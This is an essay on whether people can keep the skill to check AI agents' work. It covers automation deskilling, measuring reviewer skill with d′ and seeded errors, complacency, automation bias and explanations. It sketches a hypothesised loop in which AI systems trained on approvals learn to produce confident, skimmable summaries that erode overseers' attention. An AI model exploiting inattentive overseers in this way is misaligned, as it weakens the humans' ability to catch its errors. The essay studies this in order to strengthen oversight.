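# AI assistants and the human skill of checking their work

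## Why checking AI work depends on a human skill

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors what an AI system produces or does, and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong. Laws, company policies and chatbot disclaimers all rely on it. Oversight works only if the person can tell good output from bad. Since the early 1980s, automation researchers have suspected that working alongside a capable machine weakens that ability.

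Suppose a programmer's job is now to approve code written by an AI agent, a system that plans a task, runs commands and edits files with little step-by-step direction. She reviews 200 changes a week, and 10 of them contain a serious error. These figures are invented, but the load is realistic. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) relays one practitioner's report that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. In a 40-hour week, she has 12 minutes per change if she does nothing else. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 95 percent of the time, so a week without reported problems is weak evidence that she checks well.

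In one of the ten, the company's payment provider is sometimes slow to respond, so the agent has added a few lines that resend a subscription charge after a timeout. The code is tidy and the tests pass. But the provider may have taken the first payment even though its reply got lost, so some customers will pay twice.

To catch this, the reviewer has to know how networks fail. She also has to know that the new code bypasses a function in another file that tags each charge so that the provider ignores repeats. The changed lines don't mention that function. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agent-written changes and found that 6.5 percent named an existing part of the project outside the change, which probably understates how often reviewers draw on such knowledge. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched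 ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 real reviews. The reviewers compared their understanding of the change with the solution they expected, given what they knew of the system, and with the solution they considered ideal. When a change was too big to take in, one of them trusted the automated tests instead. In the payment case, the tests pass because they simulate a timeout in which the provider never received the charge.

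Now suppose that every change comes with the assistant's own summary, and the reviewer, short of time, starts accepting the summaries without reading the code. Most of the summaries are right because most of the changes are. After a year, the system contains about 10,000 changes that she approved but did not read. She knows the system as it was a year ago, and she wouldn't know if someone had moved or replaced the tagging function. She also hasn't learned much from the errors she missed, because the accounts department tends to discover a double charge weeks later. Whether her general ability to read code has also faded is a separate, empirical question.

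One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reads the agent's code afterwards to keep a "mental model of how the code works". Among 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. These figures count worries and do not measure lost skill.

### Producing work and judging it

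The reviewer is the supervisor who must decide whether an AI system's output is acceptable. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Agents also ask permission to take actions such as running a command or opening a file. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about reviewing code and approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without checking it closely.

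Diligence is not enough for the job. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer reported, while admitting to being no judge of Go. What was missing was evaluative skill, the ability to tell correct output from faulty output in a given kind of work. (Measuring it takes cases with known answers, scored for false alarms as well as misses.)

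*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) separates execution (producing a first version of something) from evaluation (judging whether that version is correct and fit for use). Writing code is mostly how programmers have learned to evaluate it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). One pointed out that a person who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but comes to understand the system along the way. When an agent goes straight to the fault, the person doesn't gain that understanding.

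As AI agents take over the execution of tasks, people are left to evaluate the results. It therefore matters whether people can keep the ability to evaluate work without the practice that produced it. Gan and Gan leave this question open. They suggest that simulations or deliberate exercises might replace the practice that routine production provided, but this has to be tested task by task. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but, as Gan and Gan note, it does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

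### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She described industrial plants in which automatic control handled normal running and a human operator stood by for abnormal conditions, and she also used examples from the flight deck. By "irony" she meant circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one might expect.

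Her argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced.

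Operators' knowledge also fades without use. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. An operator who only stands by also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When something breaks, the situation is by definition unusual and calls for an operator of more than average skill, but automation has left operators with less than average skill.

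Monitoring is no easier. Besides the limits of human attention, it has a logical problem. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better and faster than the operator, yet the company now asks the operator to check them. The operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge in general terms whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

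The damage also appears late, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators. The system relies on skills that their successors will have had no chance to acquire, so a few good years after automation are weak evidence that it will keep running well. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since they give people the least practice. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that is not possible, practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

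Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from general findings about skill, memory and attention. She did not measure operators before and after automation, and her plant differs from the code review in some ways. The reviewer's position is easier in that she rarely has to take over within minutes. But no alarm alerts her to a fault, and the 10 faulty changes look much like the other 190. Her one real advantage over the plant operator is that reading a change closely exercises the skill she needs, while watching a steady dial does not, but she loses that advantage when she reads the summary instead.

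### The argument applied to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) updates Bainbridge's argument and summarizes it as "Oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws together other people's studies and adds no new experiment.

The person overseeing an AI agent is usually also its user, which creates a conflict: they want the task finished, but they must also grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee what might go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and people tire of approving them and stop looking closely. The agent also takes over the searching for evidence and weighing of alternatives that kept its overseer sharp. Experienced people lose the habit, and newcomers may never form it.

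The argument so far is Bainbridge's, with a language model in place of the plant controller, but AI systems can add a feedback loop. Developers commonly train and evaluate these systems on signals from users, including approval. A tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next overseer even less careful. When the reviewer in the running example approves the double charge, her click may count as evidence that the change was good. A system trained on approvals can therefore adapt to an inattentive operator, which the plant controllers of 1983 did not do. Mitchell and her co-authors present the loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it from end to end.

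Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is the weakest of the replies, since it relies on self-reports and early findings. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They concede that these help, but argue that a reader needs judgement to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The third objection is that well-aligned systems will not need watching. They have a good answer, which is that a leading alignment method trains systems on human preferences and so depends on the same judgement that is in doubt.

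The slogan claims too much, because most of the evidence behind it concerns people who let AI do their work, not people who check that work closely. A reviewer who traces each change through the code is practising while overseeing the AI. Mitchell and her co-authors give a reason to fear a more distant kind of oversight, in which people read a summary and click approve.

### Two kinds of assistant

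If that is right, the assistant's design matters. An answer-first assistant gives its conclusion before the person has formed one. On the payment change, it might open with "This makes payments more reliable by retrying after a timeout. Safe to merge." The reviewer asks whether the retries could do any harm. "No," it replies, "they run only after a timeout, and all the tests pass." Those details are true, but the change isn't safe to merge, and she can approve it in twenty seconds.

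A questioning assistant gives the person questions or hints and withholds or delays its own conclusion. For example, it might start by asking a reviewer what a change to payment code has to get right. She writes that a customer should pay once, even when the payment provider is slow. The assistant then asks what the code does when the provider is slow. To answer, she has to open the function, which sends a second charge without checking whether the first went through. She will see the problem if she knows that a charge can go through even after the request times out. Otherwise, she may write "it tries again" and move on.

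The wording of the questions matters too. "Have you considered that customers might pay twice?" gives away the answer. The instructions for an essay-writing assistant in *Who Thinks First?* (2026) forbid such questions, as well as any verdict on the writer's position. A rule that strict would be odd for code review, because an assistant that had detected the double charge couldn't mention it. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes a milder design, which offers hints first and the full answer after the person has made an attempt. One of its participants wanted the option of seeing the answer, "but not from the beginning".

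### The argument in four premises

The case for questioning assistants as a safety measure rests on four premises, any of which could be false.

1. Catching AI errors depends on human evaluative skill. This fails if automated checks catch the serious errors without a skilled person, or if an unskilled person with good tools catches as many as an expert. Many practitioners doubt that we are there: those surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) recognised that passing tests and plausible explanations were insufficient by themselves. But that is opinion, and Gan and Gan allow that the human reserve can be small or even zero where a second, independent check is informative enough. Losing the skill would then be a misfortune for programmers and no great threat to safety.

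2. Answer-first assistance weakens that skill. The test is unaided performance, meaning how well people do on new cases with the assistant removed. If people who have worked with answer-first assistants do as well on that test as comparable people who have not, the premise is false. Good results with the assistant switched on do not count either way, because they mix the person's skill with the machine's. Some of the engineers at Anthropic reject the premise outright; one felt that quicker testing of ideas had accelerated their learning. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they could come back if needed, which would make the loss real and cheap to repair.

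3. Questioning designs preserve the skill. They might instead improve decisions only while the questions keep coming, and leave people no better than users of answer-first assistants once both groups work alone. The premise would also be in trouble if the benefit came entirely from the extra time people spend on each case, since a plain delay would then do as well as a question.

4. The loss of usefulness is worth it. Three extra minutes on each of 200 changes comes to ten hours a week, a quarter of the reviewer's working time. If she responds by skimming the last fifty changes, or by switching the questions off, more errors may get through than before. The premise fails as well if an organisation can keep the same skill more cheaply, for example by having her review a few changes each week without any assistant and letting her work at full speed on the rest.

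## The skill of checking and how to measure it

Checking work well means both rejecting faulty work and accepting sound work. A reviewer who rejects every change catches every fault but has no more skill than one who approves everything. The skill is also narrow, so a programmer who quickly spots a misspelt variable may not know that a payment can go through after a timeout. To measure whether a programmer "can still check code", one must first specify the code and the faults.

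### Judging work one can no longer do

If people can judge work that they can no longer produce, much of the worry about AI assistants goes away. Programmers could forget how to write code and still supervise the agents that write it.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and that any layperson can tell whether a website works even if engineers needed years to build it. He also notes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing it again, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. An answer key or a thorough set of tests makes checking easier, but someone has to produce those first.

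The double charge in the payment example is harder to catch than a mistake in a sudoku. Any grid that satisfies sudoku's few rules is right, but nobody has a complete list of what payment code must do. The tests pass, and the website appears to work even though it charges some customers twice. If a colleague told the reviewer that the retry skips the tagging function, she could confirm it in a minute. To find the fault herself, she has to think of the ways such code can fail, which takes much the same knowledge as writing it properly.

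*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the same people solved problems and checked solutions. Each of 195 American adults attempted three school maths problems and graded nine worked solutions to other problems. They solved 81 percent of the problems. When grading, they passed 83 percent of the sound solutions and marked down 80 percent of the solutions with a wrong answer and 75 percent of those that reached a right answer by flawed reasoning. Grading took less time than solving.

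People graded 75 percent of the solutions correctly and solved 81 percent of the problems. The grading result is a good deal weaker, because a coin toss would grade half the solutions correctly but solve almost none of the problems. When the flaw was a missing step, the graders were close to chance. This is worrying for code review, because the flaw in the payment change is also an omission.

Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to nine AI models, and the results bear on whether automated checks could replace a human checker. The models solved nearly all the problems. When grading, they often worked out the answer themselves and passed the solution when the answers matched. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, caught 83 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers. It did better than the human graders, even on a set that included harder problems, but still missed about one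 in six.

Most of these participants could do the maths, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who has lost the ability. Older research on people learning LISP, a programming language, comes closer. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes a 1988 experiment by Kessler in which some learners practised reading code and working out its result, while others practised writing code to get a given result. Each group was much better at the task it had practised. Anderson and colleagues explain this by mental rules that work in only one direction. In their account, learning that a certain function returns the first item of a list is separate from learning to use that function when you need the first item.

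The separation is not complete. *Transfer of Training between Cognitive Subskills* (Pennington et al., 1995) found substantially more transfer between the two tasks than this theory predicted. The paper attributes the extra transfer to factual knowledge of the language, which both tasks use.

The two results together suggest that a programmer who stops writing code can keep some ability to check it, provided she still reads code closely and remembers how systems fail. However, working out what a short LISP expression returns is very different from reviewing a payment system. The results also mean that a study showing people have become worse at writing code is only indirect evidence that they have become worse at checking it.

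### Hits, false alarms and d′

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of checking, since a reviewer who approves everything in the running example scores 95 percent. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, avoids this problem by scoring faulty and sound cases separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it for AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that such oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. In code review, a hit means rejecting a faulty change, and a false alarm means rejecting a sound one.

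The theory assumes that every change leaves the reviewer with a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Faulty changes make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks tidy. The reviewer rejects any change whose impression exceeds her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she gets more hits and more false alarms, but she is no better at telling faulty code from sound code.

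The sensitivity index d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the average impression from faulty changes and the average from sound ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound changes at the same rate has a d′ of 0. A reviewer who rejects 93 percent of faulty changes and 7 percent of sound ones has a d′ of about 3.

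Suppose two reviewers each check the same week's 200 changes, 10 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes caught | Sound changes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 (z = 0.84) | 40% (z = −0.25) | about 1.10 |
| B | 5 of 10 (z = 0) | 5% (z = −1.65) | about 1.65 |

B is better than A at telling faulty changes from sound ones, even though she caught fewer faults. A caught eight but also sent back 76 sound changes, while B caught five and sent back nine or ten sound changes. The theory predicts that B would catch about nine of the ten faults if she rejected 40 percent of the sound changes, and that A would catch about three if he rejected as few sound changes as B.

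A company that especially wants to avoid double charges may still prefer A's results for the week to B's. It should then ask B to be stricter. An instruction can change a reviewer's threshold in an afternoon, but it can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks, so a study should report d′ and the threshold separately.

An assistant can also move the threshold without anyone intending it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a given theme was present among 16 words. One group worked alone, and four got different forms of help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Those who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working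 alone. More knowledgeable participants had a higher d′, but knowledge made no difference to the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but an experiment on laypeople doing word puzzles is weak support for that claim.

One weakness of d′ is that it assumes impressions from faulty cases vary as much as impressions from sound ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 airport security officers searched images of bags, sometimes as usual and sometimes under instructions to be readier to call a bag suspicious. The instructions should have changed only the officers' threshold, but d′ fell, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, so impressions vary more for bags that contain one. Software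 faults surely vary at least as much in how hard they are to see.

Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second index alongside d′:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

The letter s stands for the spread of the sound cases divided by the spread of the faulty ones. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. For baggage screening, Sterchi and colleagues found that values of 0.5 to 0.6 fitted better. At 0.6, reviewers A and B both score about 1.2. At 0.5, A scores 1.22 and B scores 1.04. So B's lead depends on the equal-spread assumption, and nobody has established what s is for code review. Comparisons are safest between people with similar false-alarm rates, because the choice of index then matters little.

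### Finding enough known errors

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which cases are faulty, and in daily work nobody knows that at the time. Gan and Gan suggest seeded errors, known errors that a tester plants among otherwise verified cases. Airports already do this with software that projects pictures of guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags and then tells the officer that the threat was fictitious. Officers whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

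A seeded-error score covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant. Planted errors can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the projected threats sometimes look unrealistic. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test in which half the cases are faulty will overstate how well a reviewer catches faults in an ordinary queue where one case in twenty is faulty.

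Planting errors also changes how people search. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. When they added 50 displays with known targets and feedback to the 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the ordinary targets as well. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to whichever kind the researchers had planted more often. A reviewer who meets a planted double charge every Monday will get good at looking for double charges, and her score will be a poor guide to how often she catches anything else. (Employers might plant errors for exactly that reason, as practice.)

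The precision of the measurement also depends on the number of cases. Gan and Gan calculate that for someone who performs like reviewer B, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. If her true d′ is 1.65, such a test will usually give a result between 1.15 and 2.15. Adding sound cases helps, because at a low false-alarm rate most of the uncertainty comes from them. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

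Suppose that after a year of reading summaries, B catches 40 percent of faults instead of 50, at the same false-alarm rate. That is a serious decline for a safeguard, but her d′ has dropped by only 0.25. Researchers who gave her two tests of 200 cases, one before and one after, couldn't distinguish the drop from luck. By the same approximation, detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 1,500 faulty and 1,500 sound cases in each test. That is too many for one reviewer, so researchers have to pool results from many people, which shows how the group changed but not how she did. A small study that finds no loss of skill is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

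An ordinary week's work, with 10 faulty and 190 sound changes, is too small a test. The standard error is between 0.4 and 0.5, so the invented figures for A and B would not show which of them is better. In a small test, a reviewer may also catch all ten faults, which gives a hit rate of 100 percent, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies to people looking for hazards in images, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases, so ten hits out of ten count as 9.5.

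### What remains when the assistant is gone

A d′ score measures a person's checking skill on the day of the test. Showing that an assistant changed the score is harder. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) defines two quantities for this purpose. Both are meant for fact-checking but apply to any kind of checking.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect compares how well people judge new cases without AI, some time after different kinds of practice:

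Epistemic Transfer Effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with the assistant − later unaided accuracy after a comparison activity

To estimate it, researchers assign people at random to one kind of practice or another, wait a week or two, and then give everybody the same sort of test. The Tool-Removal Cost compares performance now, among people with the same practice behind them:

Tool-Removal Cost = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it

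Here the cases that come with the tool are chosen at random. Trattner defines both by accuracy, but researchers could use another score, such as d′.

Trattner warns that Tool-Removal Cost, despite its name, measures only what the tool adds at the time of measurement. A large value is therefore not proof of lost skill. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of faults alone and 85 percent with an assistant her company buys. A year later the assistant goes down for a day, and she catches 60 percent again. Her Tool-Removal Cost is 25 points, although she has lost no skill. If the vendor improves the assistant so that she catches 95 percent with it, her Tool-Removal Cost rises to 35 points, again without any change in her own skill.

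His own example shows how easily a drop in accuracy can mislead. He reports on a study in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims in one of three ways: with an assistant that gave its verdict at once, with an assistant that showed evidence and asked for their judgement first, or with sources and no AI. Right afterwards, the two AI groups judged eight more claims, the first four with the assistant and the last four without it. Accuracy fell from 89 to 69 percent in the answer-first group and from 92 to 64 percent in the evidence-first group. But the unassisted claims always came last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the gap. Even if the order had been varied, the comparison would have measured how much people were helped by an assistant that was always right.

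About eight days later, 474 of the participants came back and judged sixteen new claims without AI. Trattner did not detect an advantage for the evidence-first group over the answer-first group. The estimate was slightly in favor of the answer-first group, with a margin of error that just included no difference. The study also could not show whether anyone had lost skill, because it had no group without practice and used different claims at each stage.

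The choice of comparison group can change the verdict on the same assistant. In an invented example of Trattner's, people who practised with AI later score 70 percent on their own, as do people who practised without it, while people who did something unrelated score 60. The assistant made no difference compared with ordinary practice, but it raised scores by ten points compared with no practice. If the AI group scored 65 instead, practising with the assistant would still be better than not practising, but people would score five points lower than if they had done the work themselves, because they learned less or lost skill.

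An employer deciding whether to hand routine work to AI should usually look at the comparison with active practice, because staff would otherwise be doing the work themselves. Even that comparison doesn't establish deskilling. If everybody scored 55 percent at the start, the group at 65 has learned less than it might have, but nobody has lost skill. If everybody started at 75, all three groups have declined. To know which happened, researchers need an earlier test of the same people on cases of comparable difficulty.

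### Questions to ask of any study

1. Did people take the test without the assistant? The study should also state what else they could use, since a test with web search measures something different from a test without it.
2. Were the cases new? If not, people may simply have remembered the answers.
3. How long after using the assistant did the test take place? A test minutes later can pick up tiredness or a passing habit, and a test after a week cannot establish what happens over years.
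4. What did the comparison group do? Active practice shows what the assistant displaced, and no practice shows whether it taught anything. A claim that people lost a skill also needs a score from before.
5. Did people judge work or produce it? A test of writing code is indirect evidence about checking code. If they did judge work, the study should report false alarms as well as misses.

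## Complacency and automation bias as failures of attention and trust

A reviewer who scores well on a test of checking may still approve a double charge when she is busy. The test measures how well she checks when she looks closely and judges for herself, and she has less reason to do either when the assistant is usually right. Supervisors miss errors because they don't look, because they look but defer to the system, or because they can no longer tell good work from bad.

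### One missed error, three possible causes

Suppose the payment change is the 180th that the reviewer has been sent this week. The previous 179 have caused no trouble that she knows of, and the assistant's summary ends with "Safe to merge." She approves the change without opening the code. This is complacency. A course on payment systems would not help, because she would have recognised the fault if she had looked. She needs fewer changes to review, or a reason to expect that one of them is bad.

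In another version, she opens the function, sees that it sends a second charge, and suspects that a customer could pay twice. The assistant replies that the retries run only after a timeout and that all the tests pass. She assumes it has considered her worry, and approves the code. Telling her to look harder would not help, since she has already seen the fault. Writing down her own verdict before she reads the assistant's might help. A quick way to settle the disagreement would also help, such as a test in which the provider takes the money but its reply gets lost.

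Or she reads every line of the change, with no summary to sway her, and it looks fine to her. Five years ago she would have remembered that a charge can go through even when the request times out. She needs practice, or the company needs some other check. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites an observational study suggesting that the same may be true of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

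The company's records show the same click on "approve" in each case, but its logs may also show whether the reviewer opened the file. If she did, the company can test her on changes with similar faults without showing her the assistant's verdict. If she catches the faults, she was deferring to the assistant, and if she misses them, she lacks the skill, though only an earlier score can show that she once had it.

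Researchers often use "automation bias" to mean following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem it didn't flag, whether or not the person checked. Under this definition, complacency is one of the causes of automation bias, and many experiments cannot distinguish people who didn't check from those who checked but deferred to the system anyway.

### When people stop looking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems. Complacency arises when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. Someone who reviews an assistant's work while also writing code and answering messages is in this position. Neglecting the automated task is partly a way to ration attention, and it seems reasonable until the automation fails.

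Complacency affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which suggests that the line under a chatbot's window asking users to check important information is unlikely to prevent it.

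*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) suggests, however, that one kind of training does more than another. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels and gas flows, but each reading took a click and vanished after ten seconds, and they also had two side tasks.

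The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other half. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses. The students who had experienced misses had also called up more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

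These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen people, but the gap is large. Experiencing one real failure brought the warned students almost level with the experienced group, which the warning had not done. At the next missed alarm, 22 percent of the warned group and 18 percent of the experienced group overlooked the failure.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. For the last fault of the session, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong cause. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, by contrast, students who had seen false diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm. An employer who plants errors to keep reviewers alert therefore has to plant each kind of error that matters, as the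 letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues also suggest.

Most of the students who ordered the wrong repair had not checked enough. During the first nine faults, they looked up about half of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the false diagnosis looked up 89 percent. But a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis (three or four people) had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They resemble the reviewer who sees the second charge and approves it, although after so little training some may have misread the evidence.

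Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person occasionally. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists this among the well-understood ways of preventing complacency. Bainbridge recommended a period of manual control in every shift to preserve skill, and this seems to help people stay attentive too. In code review, the assistant could withhold its summary for one change in ten.

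### How far people follow wrong advice

The spacecraft aid was a simple alarm with a list of repairs, whereas a chatbot can be asked about anything and gives reasons for its answers in fluent prose. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what happens when a chatbot is wrong. They used seven puzzles that invite a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

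In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0 percent right on puzzles where it was accurate and 31.5 percent right where it was not. They opened the chat on about half of the puzzles, so the effect on those who asked must have been larger.

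When people consulted the chatbot, they adopted its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is the better measure of harm.

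Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. A supervisor who feels this confident has little reason to ask a colleague for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the related effect named in its title, which persists even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy.

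Shaw and Nave then tried to change the behaviour. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate overall but did not clearly change how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Paying people for right answers and telling them at once whether each answer was right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20 to 42 percent. But these participants still got only 45.5 percent of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent when they worked without it.

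Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested how well people judge someone else's work rather than how well they solve puzzles. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Roughly, praise counted as effective if it was specific and credited effort instead of talent. Everyone first read guidelines with examples. In each set of 20 cases, the AI's verdict was right on 16.

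The trained tutors resisted bad advice better than the lay participants did. When the AI showed only its verdict and that verdict was wrong, 66 percent of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with 76 percent of the lay participants' answers. But such cases were hard even without AI, with tutors getting 52 percent of them wrong and lay participants 54 percent. The bad advice therefore added about 14 percentage points of error for tutors and 22 for lay participants.

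The tutors also resisted good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, its verdict raised the tutors' accuracy from about 75 to 79 percent and the lay participants' from about 78 to 87 percent. Overall, the lay participants were slightly more accurate.

Working alone, the tutors scored 70 percent and the lay participants 71, so the tutors' professional training gave them no measurable advantage on this task. They trusted themselves over the AI as an expert might, but without the skill to justify it. Their results therefore don't establish that expertise is a handicap. The study provides little evidence about supervisors who really are better than the system at the work, which is the kind of supervisor that oversight needs.

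### Why explanations often fail

Explanations from an AI are meant to help people spot bad reasoning, but they can instead increase blind deference. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three sets of problems, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The explanations did not improve the results, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that explanations help, but mostly in tasks where the AI was more accurate than the people. In such tasks, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if they don't understand the explanations.

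In signal detection terms, that looks like a shift in the threshold with no gain in d′. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a written rationale made people follow both right and wrong verdicts more often, with no significant change in accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise did not make people follow wrong verdicts more often, but it did not improve accuracy either. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, which also found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores on how well people and AI perform together.

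Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that one reason for these failures is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. In their account, an explanation changes that balance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. Checking an AI's argument about a reading passage, for example, requires reading the passage, which is nearly all the work of answering the question, so the explanation won't get people to check if they were already inclined to skip that effort.

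Participants in a test of this account had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In one condition the AI gave only its answer, and in another it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so participants could catch the error by following the line, without solving the maze themselves.

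On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes as well, so the first experiment supports their account only in part. In other experiments, explanations that took less effort to follow reduced overreliance more. A list of written directions ("left, up, right, up") takes much more effort to follow than a coloured line. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Cognitive forcing functions change the same balance between effort and reward, because they make people reason before they can accept an answer.

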